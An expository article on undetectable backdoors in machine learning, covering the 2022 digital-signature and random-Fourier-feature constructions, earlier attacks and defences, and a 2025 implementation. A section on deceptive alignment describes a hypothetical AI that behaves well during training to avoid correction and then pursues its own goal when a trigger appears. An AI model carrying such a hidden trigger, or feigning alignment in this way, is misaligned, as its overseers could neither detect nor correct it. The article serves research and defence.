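# Undetectable backdoors in machine learning: from cryptography to hidden goals in AI

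## Before 2022: backdoors without definitions, and the ideas needed to define them

A backdoor in a machine learning model is a change to the model that alters its output on inputs carrying a secret trigger and almost nowhere else. A model here is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training algorithm sets from examples. Most of the theory concerns classifiers, which are models that output a label such as "approve" or "refuse". Security researchers have planted backdoors and looked for ways to detect them since 2017. In 2022 cryptographers proved that no efficient test can detect some backdoors. Since 2024, researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, have used backdoors as a stand-in for an AI that behaves well in training and pursues a different goal afterwards.

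### The bank and its loan classifier

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard illustration. A bank lacks the computing power and expertise to train a classifier that decides on loan applications, so it pays an outside provider, "Snoogle", to do it. The classifier takes a customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount, and returns a decision. On delivery, the bank runs the obvious check by measuring the classifier's accuracy on applications it withheld from Snoogle.

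Snoogle can pass this check and still control the classifier. Suppose it builds in a mechanism that approves any application in which a few unimportant digits, such as the last digits of the requested amount, match a secret pattern. Only Snoogle holds the backdoor key, the secret needed to turn an ordinary application into a trigger. It can then sell a "profile-cleaning" service that tells customers which digits to change to get the loan.

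Random spot checks would almost certainly miss this. If an ordinary application triggers the mechanism with probability one in a trillion, a bank that tries a million applications has about one chance in a million of hitting a trigger. The bank could instead test robustness by varying one application slightly and watching for a flipped decision. Snoogle's mechanism puts a flip within a few digits of every application, but the bank has to search for it without the key, and the number of variations doubles with each bit the bank is willing to vary. Finding a flip would also be weak evidence of a backdoor, because honestly trained classifiers have adversarial examples too, inputs that get the wrong label after a tiny change.

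A backdoor can work on a few chosen inputs or on any input. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a tax office that buys a fraud detector. The seller could build in a secret list of people whose filings always pass, or arrange for any filing to pass after a small edit, such as a particular way of abbreviating the street address. The list amounts to a few fixed triggers, while the edit requires a key, as do all the 2022 constructions.

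### Attacks and defences from 2017

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) studies a user who sends a trainer training data and the architecture of a neural network (the number and size of its layers), and gets weights back. The user accepts the network if its accuracy on private validation data reaches a threshold. A trainer who could choose the architecture could easily plant a backdoor by adding a second network that recognises the trigger and overrides the honest network's output. Since the user fixes the architecture, the same weights have to both give the honest answers and respond to the trigger. Gu and colleagues achieved this mainly by tampering with the training data.

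Gu and colleagues' digit recogniser misread handwritten digits that had a small "x" in the corner. Their street-sign classifier mistook stop signs with a special sticker for speed-limit signs. With a trigger as plain as a yellow Post-it note, it lost less than 1% of its accuracy on ordinary images. A backdoor in a classifier of US signs also survived retraining on Swedish signs, and the retrained classifier lost 25% of its accuracy on average when the trigger was present. Gu and colleagues called such backdoors "stealthy" because people find the behaviour of neural networks hard to explain. That was fair given the tools of 2017, but it left open whether better tools could find the backdoors.

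Two better defences appeared in 2018: Spectral Signatures, which looks for the statistical trace that tampered examples leave in a network's internal representations, and Fine Pruning, which deletes neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs. In 2019 the US Army Research Office and IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, launched TrojAI, a detection programme. In *SoK*, a review of how researchers evaluate defences, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) counted seven defence papers at nine leading conferences by the end of 2020, then 15 in 2021, 24 in 2022 and 51 in 2023.

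Despite the growing number of papers, Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020) judged in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* that defences were far behind attacks. No single defence stopped every kind of backdoor, and an attacker who adapted to a defence could sometimes get round it. *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* (2020) compared defences side by side and attributed much of the problem to how they were tested. Researchers tried few attack settings, almost always assumed that every triggered image would be assigned to one target class, and neglected attackers who deliberately violated a defence's assumptions. These habits persisted in the 183 defences that Abad and colleagues reviewed. Over 73% had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two collections of very small images, and almost none had been tested against an attacker who knew the defence. When Abad and colleagues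 re-ran selected defences under harder conditions, the defences performed well below the published claims.

Throughout this period, "undetectable" meant roughly "missed by the detectors we tried". In 2021, for example, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin set weights by hand and reported that their backdoors "do not introduce artifacts". Goldwasser and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that this claim rested on beating the existing defences and did not define an artifact. They allowed that some of the handcrafted backdoors might well be undetectable in a strict sense, but nobody could tell because nobody had yet defined that sense.

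### Efficient tests and indistinguishability

To prove that nobody can find a backdoor, one must define who is looking for it and what counts as finding it. Cryptographers had answered both questions for ciphers decades earlier.

A bank with unlimited time could run its classifier on every possible application. If an application takes 100 bits, there are 2^100 of them, and a machine that decides a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years. Cryptographers therefore restrict the searcher to efficient algorithms, which may use randomness and whose running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size n of the problem, such as n^2 or n^10. This definition includes algorithms that are too slow to use in practice, since n^10 steps are too many even for moderate n, so a theorem that rules out all efficient tests is stronger.

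Success needs a threshold too, because a test that guesses between "clean" and "backdoored" is right half the time. Suppose a test A receives a sample Z from one of two distributions, P or Q, and outputs 0 or 1. Its advantage is

|Pr[A(Z) = 1 when Z comes from P] − Pr[A(Z) = 1 when Z comes from Q]|.

An advantage is negligible if, for every polynomial p, it is smaller than 1/p(n) once n is large enough. So 2^(−n) is negligible and 1/n^10 is not. The definition uses polynomials because an efficient test can be repeated a polynomial number of times. A test with advantage 1/n^10 that can draw fresh samples becomes nearly certain after about n^20 of them, but a negligible advantage stays negligible after any polynomial number of repetitions.

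P and Q are computationally indistinguishable if every efficient algorithm has only negligible advantage in telling them apart. (Strictly, P and Q are sequences with one distribution for each n.) Two such distributions can still be very different. For example, a generator that stretches n random bits into 2n bits can produce at most 2^n of the 2^(2n) strings of that length, so nearly all strings never occur, and an algorithm with unlimited time could list the ones that do. Yet if the generator is secure, no efficient algorithm can tell its output from 2n coin tosses with more than negligible advantage.

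In the loan example, one distribution is over the classifiers that honest training would deliver, and the other is over those that Snoogle delivers. If the two are computationally indistinguishable, no polynomial-time audit helps the bank. The auditor may only be able to query the model (black-box) or may have all its weights (white-box), and the 2022 paper has constructions for both cases. Indistinguishability is also transitive. If no efficient test separates P from Q or Q from R, none separates P from R, because the distinguishing advantages at most add up. Cryptographers routinely use this in hybrid arguments, which connect two distributions through a series of intermediate ones, each differing from the next by a single small change.

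### Hardness assumptions, reductions and obfuscation

Nobody has proved that good generators exist. A proof would also settle the most famous open question in computer science, whether P equals NP, by showing that they differ. Cryptographers instead start from an assumption, and the weakest common one is that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute, but no efficient algorithm, given the output on a random input, can find an input that produces it except with negligible probability. Multiplying two large primes is a candidate, since recovering the primes from the product appears to be very hard. Cryptographers can build both good generators and digital signatures from any one-way function.

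A reduction connects a hardness assumption to a theorem. To show that no efficient algorithm detects a certain backdoor, one supposes that an efficient detector exists and uses it to build an efficient algorithm for a problem widely believed to be hard. If that problem has no efficient algorithm, no efficient detector exists.

One of the 2022 constructions relies on the hardness of a lattice problem. A lattice is a regular grid of points in n dimensions, and the problem is to estimate the distance from the origin to the nearest other grid point, up to a polynomial factor. This is easy in two dimensions, but every known algorithm takes exponential time in high dimensions. Encryption designed to resist quantum computers relies on such problems being hard. The reduction is from the worst case, so a working backdoor detector would yield a fast quantum algorithm for every lattice.

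A proof of this type has practical limits. The assumption could be false, and the conclusion only describes how the required effort grows as n becomes large, so it doesn't give the effort needed to inspect a particular network of fixed size.

Another tool, indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), hides how a program works. It efficiently rewrites a program without changing its behaviour, so that if two programs have equal size and give the same output on every input, no efficient algorithm can tell which of them a rewritten version came from. For example, programs computing (x + 1)^2 and x^2 + 2x + 1 reach the same value by different steps, but after padding to equal size and obfuscation, a reader of the code could not tell which was the original. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) dates the study of iO to work by Barak and colleagues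 in 2001, and credits Jain, Lin and Sahai with the first construction from well-studied assumptions, in 2021. The guarantee covers only programs that agree on every input. A backdoored classifier disagrees with the clean one on its triggers, so Goldwasser and colleagues warned that iO is too weak to make a backdoor white-box undetectable by itself. An obfuscated program also looks very different from one produced by ordinary training.

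### VC dimension and PAC learning

Learning theory offers a way to measure how much room there is for a backdoor. It studies classes of functions, such as all the classifiers that one network architecture can compute. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a class is the size of the largest set of points that functions in the class can label in every possible way.

Intervals on a line are a small example. Each function in the class labels the points inside some interval 1 and all others 0. Given two points, an interval can contain neither, only the left one, only the right one, or both, so all four labellings occur. With three points, the labelling 1, 0, 1 is impossible, because an interval that contains the outer points also contains the middle one. The VC dimension is therefore 2.

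In PAC learning ("probably approximately correct"), which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, a learner receives random labelled examples of an unknown function in the class. Whatever the distribution of inputs, it must, with probability at least 1 − δ, output a function that errs on at most a fraction ε of inputs. For intervals, the learner can return the smallest interval that covers all the examples labelled 1. It then errs only in the gaps at the two ends. If the total error exceeds ε, at least one gap has probability above ε/2 and all m examples missed it. The chance of this is at most 2(1 − ε/2)^m, and (2/ε) ln(2/δ) examples bring it below δ. For an error of 5% with 99% confidence, 212 examples suffice.

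In general, the number of examples required is polynomial in the VC dimension, 1/ε and log(1/δ). The sense of PAC learnable that matters for backdoors also requires the computation to be polynomial, which is a stricter requirement. Boolean circuits of polynomial size and logarithmic depth have polynomial VC dimension, since a class whose members can each be described in R bits has VC dimension at most R. But Kearns and Valiant showed that no efficient algorithm learns them if it is hard to take cube roots modulo a product of two unknown primes.

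Intervals also show why the measure matters for backdoors. Suppose a provider must deliver an interval but wants to flip the label of one point deep inside the true interval. Any interval that leaves out this point also leaves out everything on one side of it, so the change is large and a modest sample will reveal it. In a class that can label many points in every possible way, the provider can flip one point's label without changing the others. Christiano and colleagues formalized this observation as a theorem in 2024.

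### Deceptive alignment

A model might also acquire a second mode of behaviour that nobody planted. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) considers trained systems that search for actions serving an internal objective, which may differ from the base objective that training rewards. Such a system is deceptively aligned if it performs well on the base objective because it judges that training would otherwise modify it. In the paper's toy example, a robot makes five runs on a 3 × 3 grid and can be corrected only after the first and second runs. Training rewards reaching corner A, but the robot's own objective is to reach corner B in as many runs as possible. If it goes to B on the first run, training corrects it and it never reaches B again. If it goes to A on the first two runs, it is not corrected and reaches B on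 the remaining three. The paper gives three conditions for deceptive alignment: the system's objective must extend across updates to its weights, it must model that training selects for a particular objective, and it must expect the threat of modification to end. Hubinger and colleagues described the analysis as speculative.

A deceptively aligned system resembles a backdoored one because it behaves well on everything its developers test until it detects a sign that training is over, much as Snoogle's classifier behaves well until the right digits appear. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that this sign could be a factorisation of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number whose prime factors nobody knows. A system can check a claimed factorisation with a single multiplication, but developers cannot put a correct one into the training data until somebody finds it. The parallel is loose in places,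 since nobody chooses the trigger or holds a key, and there may be no trigger at all. A robot that cannot tell which run it is in still does best, by its own objective, to head for B at random with some fixed probability. Work from 2024 to 2026 examined how far the parallel holds.

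## 2022: a backdoor made from digital signatures

### Train, Backdoor and Activate

Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor by comparison with an honest training procedure, Train. Train can be any efficient algorithm that draws labelled examples from a data distribution D and returns a classifier h, which answers +1 or −1 on every input. A backdoor for Train consists of two more efficient algorithms. Backdoor also draws examples from D, but it returns a classifier g together with a backdoor key. Activate takes an input x and the key, and returns an input x' such that

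- x' lies within a fixed distance γ of x, and
- g(x') = −g(x).

In the loan example, Snoogle runs Backdoor instead of honest training and offers Activate as its profile-cleaning service. If the model returns a number between −1 and +1 instead of a label, Activate also takes a target of +1 or −1 and must bring the model's output close to it.

The backdoor is undetectable if, for every distribution D, no efficient test can distinguish the classifiers returned by Backdoor from those returned by Train. It is black-box undetectable if every efficient test that can only query the classifier has an advantage over guessing that is negligible in n, the security parameter. The provider chooses n, and a larger n makes the backdoor harder to find but requires longer inputs. White-box undetectability, where the test also has access to the weights, needs a different construction.

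The definition doesn't need a separate accuracy requirement, because if g made noticeably more errors on D than h does, measuring their error rates would be enough to tell them apart.

The definition also doesn't require the key to be the only way to flip g's answers. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that this makes it hard to say how much power the key gives. Ordinary classifiers have adversarial examples, and if people without the key can find changes as small as the ones Activate makes, the key gives its holder little extra power.

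### A backdoor made from a checksum

Goldwasser and colleagues start with a simple backdoor that uses no cryptography. The provider of a network N that takes d numbers as input divides the d positions into n blocks and picks a secret string v of n random bits. It then adds a check that depends only on the signs of the inputs. The check computes a parity for each block, which is 1 if the block contains an odd number of inputs that are zero or positive, and 0 otherwise. The check passes if the n parities, in order, equal v.

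The new network runs this check alongside N. If the check fails, the network outputs N(x). If it passes, the network outputs the sign of the value at one designated position in the input, so the holder of v can also choose the answer. This works for any network of threshold units (units that output 1 if a weighted sum of their inputs reaches some value, and 0 otherwise), because such units can compute AND, OR and NOT.

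Suppose the input has nine numbers in three blocks, with signs 110, 010 and 111. The parities are 0, 1 and 1. If v is 101, the first two blocks are wrong, and flipping the sign of any one number in each of them makes the check pass. In general, the holder of v changes at most n signs to pass the check, and one more to set the answer. Flipping the sign of a number near zero barely changes it, so the changes can be small if each block contains such a number.

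In this toy version, one random input in eight passes by accident. With n = 128, all 128 parities have to match, and for any given input the chance of this over the random choice of v is 2^(−128), or about 3 in 10^39. A bank that runs ten million old applications through the classifier has a chance of about 3 in 10^32 of triggering the backdoor. A deliberate search is hardly more likely to succeed, because each failed query rules out only one of the 2^128 possible strings. A tester who makes q queries therefore succeeds with probability at most q/2^128. At a billion queries a second, trying every string would take about 10^22 years.

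This bound doesn't depend on any hardness assumption, so extra computing power doesn't help a tester who can only make queries, and the checksum is already black-box undetectable. Its weakness is that the same v is used to check triggers and to make them, so anyone who reads the weights can find v and use the backdoor. The triggers also leak v, because they all have the same n parities. A customer who knows the blocks can compute v from a single cleaned application and then clean profiles for others. A large enough collection of cleaned applications reveals the blocks as well.

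### From checksum to signature

A digital signature scheme has a secret signing key, which turns a message into a signature (a string of bits), and a public verification key, which anyone can use to check whether a signature is valid for a message. The scheme is strongly unforgeable if no efficient attacker can produce a new valid pair of message and signature, except with negligible probability, even when the attacker has the verification key and can obtain signatures on messages of its choice. Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* (2023) credits Goldwasser and two colleagues with the first scheme that had a rigorous security proof, in 1988.

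To build the backdoor, the provider reads each d-bit input as three parts (w, y, σ). The last n bits are σ, a candidate signature. The bit before them is y, and w is everything else. The provider trains an honest classifier h, generates a pair of keys, and delivers

g(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if σ is a valid signature on the message (w, y), and h(w, y, σ) otherwise.

To trigger the backdoor, Activate sets y according to the desired output, signs (w, y) with the signing key and writes the signature into the last n bits. This changes at most n + 1 bits, however long w is. The backdoor key is the signing key, which isn't in g because g needs only the verification key. Because the signature covers w, copying it into someone else's application doesn't trigger the backdoor.

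A signature in Ed25519, a widely used scheme, has 512 bits, or about 155 decimal digits. A loan application doesn't have that many unimportant digits, so the loan example is only an illustration of the signature backdoor. A photograph has plenty of room for a signature, because changes to the lowest-order bit of each colour value are invisible to the eye.

On long inputs, the backdoor needs far fewer bit flips than a general argument about adversarial examples would suggest. If a classifier errs on 1% of all d-bit strings, then almost every string is within a small multiple of √d bit flips of an error (Choi and Wu 2026, *Lecture 16*, notes on a lecture by Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a co-author of the 2022 paper). For a million bits this comes to about 3,000 flips, while inserting an Ed25519 signature and the bit y takes at most 513. The signature backdoor also works on every input, and Activate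 finds the trigger immediately, whereas the general argument covers only almost all inputs, assumes that the bits are independent, and gives no way to find the errors.

### The theorem and why it holds

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that if one-way functions exist, then every training procedure has a backdoor that is black-box undetectable and non-replicable. They assume one-way functions only because these are enough to build strongly unforgeable signatures.

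The proof of undetectability is a reduction. Suppose an efficient test A tells h from g with advantage ε. The two classifiers agree on every input that doesn't contain a valid signature, so A gets the same answers from both until it submits a validly signed input. It must therefore submit one with probability at least ε. A forger who has only the verification key can run Train to get h, build g from h and the key, let A query g, and check every query for a valid signature. With probability at least ε, the forger finds one, and it is a forgery because nobody used the signing key to make it. Since the scheme is unforgeable, ε must be negligible.

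The forger could also give A the complete code of g, and any input A found on which g and h differ would still be a forgery. So a user who reads the code and copies out the verification key still can't efficiently find any input on which the backdoored and honest models disagree. The checksum doesn't have this property because its code contains v.

The theorem covers every training procedure, including those designed to resist adversarial examples. Suppose Train returned only classifiers with no adversarial examples. The provider could still deliver a classifier in which every input has an adversarial example close by, and no efficient test that only queries the classifiers could tell them apart. An efficient black-box test for robustness would therefore pass the backdoored classifier almost as often as the honestly trained one.

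This is a problem for a bank that buys a finished classifier and tests it on data. It is less clearly a problem for the user that Gu and colleagues described in 2017, who fixes the architecture in advance and expects weights that fit it, because the provider has to build a verification circuit within that architecture.

### What customers can learn from triggers

Snoogle has to show customers the triggers it sells them. A backdoor is non-replicable if seeing triggers doesn't help anyone make new ones. The formal definition compares two efficient attackers who both have g. One can also query Activate for triggers on polynomially many inputs of its choice, while the other gets no triggers. Each tries to find two inputs within distance γ of each other on which g gives different outputs. The backdoor is non-replicable if, for every attacker with access to Activate, there is an attacker without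 it whose probability of success differs by only a negligible amount.

The definition compares attackers because g may have ordinary adversarial examples, which an attacker can find without any triggers. Choi and Wu give a simpler version, which requires that nobody who has only g can find a nearby input that flips g's answer. A backdoor in a typical image classifier would not satisfy this version, since people routinely find adversarial examples for such classifiers.

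The definition also bars an attacker from submitting a trigger that it received from Activate. Otherwise the attacker could request one trigger, change a bit of it to get an ordinary input with the ordinary answer, and submit the pair as if it had found a new trigger.

The signature backdoor satisfies the definition because making a new trigger would require forging a signature. An attacker that succeeds must therefore have found an ordinary adversarial example, which it could have done without Activate. To show this, Goldwasser and colleagues have an attacker without access to Activate generate its own pair of keys, put the verification key into g, and run the attacker that expects access on the result. It can answer every request for a trigger itself because it has the matching signing key. The resulting adversarial example contains no valid signature, so it also works on the original g.

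This means that a customer who has bought one cleaned application from Snoogle, or even a thousand, can't use them to start a competing business.

### Training the classifier further

The bank might keep training the classifier on its own data, hoping to disrupt any backdoor. Gradient descent, the standard method, adjusts each weight according to how much a small change in that weight alone would change the loss, a measure of the network's errors. If small changes in a weight make no difference on any training example, the weight doesn't change.

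This helps the signature backdoor. The bank can't produce a valid signature, so the verification circuit rejects every example the bank trains on. If the circuit ends in a threshold unit, or in a ReLU (a unit that outputs 0 whenever its input is negative), it still rejects those examples after small changes to its weights. The rest of the network learns from the new data, and the backdoor survives.

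More generally, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that any network N can be rewritten as a network N' that computes the same function and that gradient descent leaves unchanged, for any loss, data and number of steps. N' consists of three copies of N side by side, plus one output unit that takes their majority vote, so it is about three times as large as N and one layer deeper.

The proof checks one weight at a time:

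- If the weight is inside one of the copies, changing it can affect only that copy's output, and the other two copies outvote it.
- If the weight is in the output unit, the three copies agree, so the unit receives either three 0s or three 1s. It adds up its inputs and outputs 1 if the sum is at least 3/2. Any threshold strictly between 0 and 3 would give the same answer, and so would replacing the weight on one copy, which is 1, by any number above −1/2.

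So the derivative of the output with respect to every weight is zero, and gradient descent has no direction in which to move.

I would not read too much into this result as a practical attack. The copies have to output 0 or 1, and the final vote is a threshold, whose derivative is zero almost everywhere anyway. A bank that retrained N' on its own data would see no change at all, which would strongly suggest that something was wrong. The three copies protect only against changes to one weight at a time, so a user who altered many weights at once, for example by adding noise to all of them, could change the output. A fixed verification circuit beside a classifier that keeps learning seems a more realistic worry. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether their white-box backdoors can persist, and *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) did not test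 this.

### A working version from 2025

In *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025), Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra attached a signature verifier to standard image classifiers. To make a trigger image, they hid a message and a signature in the lowest-order bits of certain pixels. The message contains a text chosen by the attacker and the image's true label. If the signature is valid, the verifier changes the output to a wrong label.

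| Images and signature scheme | Clean model | Backdoored model, signature in the wrong place | Backdoored model, valid signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Ed25519 | 92.26% | 92.29% | 0.80% |
| ImageNet, Ed25519 | 80.11% | 80.11% | 1.03% |
| ImageNet, Dilithium2 | 80.11% | 80.11% | 1.03% |

The percentages are accuracies. Shifting the hidden data by a single pixel stopped the backdoor from working. Dilithium2, a scheme designed to resist quantum computers, has signatures of about 19,000 bits. These are too long for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 colour values, but fit into ImageNet images of 224 × 224 pixels.

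This version is weaker than the 2022 construction because the verifier checks only the hidden message and its signature, and the message doesn't depend on the rest of the image. Anyone who got hold of one trigger image could copy its hidden bits into other images and set off the backdoor there. Goldwasser and colleagues prevent this by signing everything outside the signature.

The backdoor also slows the network down. With Dilithium2 and the smallest network, extracting the message and signature took up to 25.8 times longer than classifying the image normally. Ordinary images should be slow too, because the extraction comes before the verifier knows whether the signature is valid. The formal definition of black-box undetectability covers only outputs, but a real user could also measure the delay. Ngo and colleagues expect better ways of hiding the data to reduce it.

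They also use the same mechanism to protect a model's owner. The owner signs a set of images with deliberately wrong labels, and can later prove ownership because the model gives those labels when it receives the valid signatures. In their test, the model gave all of these labels when it received valid signatures. Without them, it gave 14% of the labels on CIFAR-10 and none on ImageNet.

### What a reader of the weights can see

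The signature construction does not hide the verifier. Michael Kim, one of the 2022 authors, told Quanta Magazine that it could be a separate piece of code, perhaps a few lines of Python, added to the network. Someone who reads the model would then see that it treats certain inputs differently, but could not tell which ones.

The provider can make the verifier look more like part of a network. With a suitable change to the signature scheme, a network of fixed depth can verify any signature. The new signature also records every step of the old verification, so the network only has to check many small steps at once and combine the results with one large AND. Goldwasser and colleagues also work out a version based on lattice problems that needs just four layers. In this scheme a signature is valid if it solves a set of linear equations modulo a number q. The layers do the following:

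1. Multiply each bit of the message by each bit of the signature.
2. Compute the linear equations from these products and apply a sine function, which is close to zero exactly when an equation holds or nearly holds modulo q.
3. Turn each result into 1 if it is close to zero and 0 otherwise.
4. Check that all the results are 1.

A network with four or more layers gets no deeper when the provider adds this circuit. Goldwasser and colleagues thought the result would look more natural than a general-purpose verifier, but they could not prove that it is undetectable to someone with the weights. Sine units would stand out in most networks today.

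A user who knows where the signature goes can easily disable the backdoor. Choi and Wu suggest overwriting those positions with zeros or random bits before each input reaches the model. This does little harm if the positions hold nothing important, but a user who hasn't found the verifier has to guess which positions to overwrite.

Goldwasser and colleagues asked whether a backdoor in a natural training procedure could be both non-replicable and white-box undetectable. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) combines the two properties by placing a signature check inside an obfuscated network. Bogdanov and colleagues object that the honest models in that work must also contain obfuscated circuits, and they consider these models more contrived than those in their own construction.

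## 2022: a backdoor hidden in the random weights

Anyone who reads the weights of a network with the signature backdoor can find the verifier. Goldwasser and colleagues built a second backdoor that is white-box undetectable, meaning no efficient test can find it even with the classifier's complete description, including its architecture and weights. A test with that description can also run the classifier on any input, so a white-box undetectable backdoor is black-box undetectable too. This second backdoor stays undetectable even if the test also sees the training data.

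This requirement covers every efficient method of inspection, including methods not yet invented, so the provider has few ways to hide a backdoor. An extra circuit would show up in the weights. Tampered training data probably would too, since defences such as Spectral Signatures look for the traces it leaves. The provider can still tamper with the random choices in honest training, and Goldwasser and colleagues chose a training method in which the network's first layer consists entirely of random numbers.

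### Random Fourier features

A linear classifier multiplies each input number by a weight, adds up the products and answers according to the sign of the sum. It is easy to train, but it can only separate two classes with a flat boundary. In 2007 Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht proposed computing many random functions of the input first, called random Fourier features, and training a linear classifier on their values. Each feature has the form

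φ(x) = cos(2π(⟨g, x⟩ + b)).

Here x is an input of d numbers, and g is a list of d numbers drawn independently from the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). The inner product ⟨g, x⟩ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The offset b is a random number between 0 and 1. The cosine completes a full cycle whenever ⟨g, x⟩ + b grows by 1, so the feature depends only on the fractional part of this sum, which is the feature's phase.

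With m features, the classifier is

h(x) = sgn(w₁ cos(2π(⟨g₁, x⟩ + b₁)) + … + wₘ cos(2π(⟨gₘ, x⟩ + bₘ))),

where sgn is +1 for positive numbers and −1 for negative ones. This is a neural network with one hidden layer of cosine units. Training sets only the output weights w₁, …, wₘ, and the g's and b's keep their initial random values.

Random features are useful because together they measure how similar two inputs are. The product φ(x)φ(y), averaged over the random choice of g and b, equals ½ exp(−2π²‖x − y‖²), where ‖x − y‖ is the distance between x and y. This average is 0.5 for identical inputs, about 0.41 at distance 0.1 and about one billionth at distance 1. With enough features, the linear classifier therefore behaves much like one that compares each new input with the training examples and gives weight only to the close ones.

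### Continuous Learning With Errors

To plant the backdoor, the provider draws the g's from a different distribution, based on a cryptography problem called Learning With Errors (LWE). In LWE, which Oded Regev introduced in 2005, a solver has to find a secret vector from many linear equations modulo a number q, each slightly wrong because of random noise. Ordinary elimination would solve the equations quickly without the noise, but the noise appears to make the problem hard, and many encryption schemes rely on this.

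Bruna, Regev and colleagues (2020), in *Continuous LWE*, replaced the whole numbers modulo q with real numbers. In their problem, Continuous Learning With Errors (CLWE), there is a secret direction u, a vector of length 1 in n dimensions. Each sample is a pair (y, z), where y is a vector of n standard normal numbers and

z = γ⟨y, u⟩ + e (mod 1).

"Mod 1" means keeping only the fractional part. The noise e is a small normal random number with standard deviation β, and γ is at least 2√n. In the search version, the solver has to find u. In the decision version, it has to tell such pairs from pairs in which z is a random number between 0 and 1. The noise is essential here too, because Bruna and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for β = 0.

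Suppose we now keep only the samples whose z is very close to ½, and discard the z's. For every remaining y, γ⟨y, u⟩ is close to a whole number plus ½. The y's therefore lie in thin parallel layers perpendicular to u, instead of filling the round cloud of a normal distribution evenly. Each layer is about β/γ thick and 1/γ from the next, so cryptographers call the distribution "Gaussian pancakes". In 100 dimensions with γ = 20, the layers are 0.05 apart, so about 80 of them cover the central part of the cloud, between −2 and 2.

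Goldwasser and colleagues draw each g from these layers. The backdoor key is the vector s = γu, and Activate adds it to the input, so x' = x + s.

### How the key flips the answer

If a feature's phase on some input is 0.1, its value is cos(2π × 0.1) = cos 36° = 0.81. Adding the key to the input raises ⟨g, x⟩ by ⟨g, s⟩, which is a whole number plus ½. The whole number doesn't affect the cosine, so the phase moves to 0.6 and the value becomes cos 216° = −0.81.

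The layers have some thickness, so ⟨g, s⟩ is slightly off its ideal value. With an error of 0.01, adding the key moves the phase to 0.61 and the feature's value to about −0.77. Adding the key again, with the same error, brings the phase to 0.12 and the value to 0.73, close to its original value.

If every feature changes sign, so does every weighted sum of the features. The provider therefore doesn't need to tamper with the training of the output layer. The backdoor works however the output weights are chosen, even by methods that produce linear classifiers with guaranteed resistance to adversarial examples. The classifier must not add a constant to the sum, because the constant would not change sign.

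The small errors could matter for an input whose sum is very close to zero. With 10,000 features, phases that are each off by at most one millionth, and output weights whose squares add up to 1, the sum after adding the key differs from the exact negative of the original sum by at most about 0.0006. The label therefore flips for every input whose sum is further from zero than that. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that honest training keeps the sum for every input at least 1/p(m) from zero for some polynomial p, and choose the noise to be smaller still. For inputs nearer the boundary, they suggest using the usual methods for adversarial examples to flip the label.

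A key that changed every number in the input would be conspicuous, so the provider hides a low-dimensional set of layers inside a higher-dimensional vector. The provider picks n of the d input positions at random, draws the entries of each g at those positions from the layers, and draws the other entries from an ordinary normal distribution. The key is then zero outside the n chosen positions. In the theorem, n can be d^(1/c) for any whole number c, and the key has length 2√n.

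For an input of a million numbers, c = 2 gives a key that changes 1,000 of them and has length 63, while c = 3 gives one that changes 100 and has length 20. In both cases, each chosen number typically changes by about 2. A larger c makes the key sparser but also makes the backdoor easier to find, because the hardness depends on a problem in n dimensions instead of d. A dimension of 100 is small compared with the 512 or more used in deployed lattice encryption schemes.

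### Why an efficient test cannot find the layers

The proof is a reduction. Suppose an efficient test can tell backdoored classifiers from honest ones. Someone who receives m vectors, and wants to know whether they come from the normal distribution or from the layers, can use the test as follows:

1. Take the m vectors as g₁, …, gₘ and draw the offsets b₁, …, bₘ at random.
2. Draw labelled examples, compute their features and train the output weights honestly.
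3. Give the finished classifier to the test and adopt its answer.

The result is exactly what Train returns if the vectors are normal, and what Backdoor returns if they come from the layers. The test therefore recognises the layers with the same advantage it has in telling the two outputs apart.

Anyone who can recognise the layers can solve the decision version of CLWE by keeping the samples with z near ½ and filling the remaining positions with normally distributed numbers. The last step connects CLWE to lattices. Every lattice L has a dual lattice, which contains the vectors whose inner product with every vector of L is a whole number. Suppose we know a point t = v + r, where v is a nearby dual lattice point and r is the unknown gap, and we want to find v. For a random vector y from L, ⟨y, t⟩ = ⟨y, v⟩ + ⟨y, r⟩. The first term is a whole number, so the fractional part of ⟨y, t⟩ depends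 only on ⟨y, r⟩. After some added noise and rescaling, y and this fractional part form a CLWE sample whose secret direction is the direction of r. An algorithm that solves CLWE can therefore be used to find r, which gives v = t − r.

Bruna and colleagues combine this with a quantum procedure from Regev's work on LWE, which uses the solutions for such nearby points to generate shorter random vectors of L. The procedure repeats until the vectors are short enough to solve the original lattice problem. Each round loses a factor of about √n, and the condition γ ≥ 2√n makes up for the loss. An efficient CLWE solver would therefore give an efficient quantum algorithm for approximate versions of two problems on every lattice: estimating the length of the shortest nonzero vector, and finding n short vectors that point in independent directions. Undetectability follows if at least one of these problems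 is hard for quantum computers.

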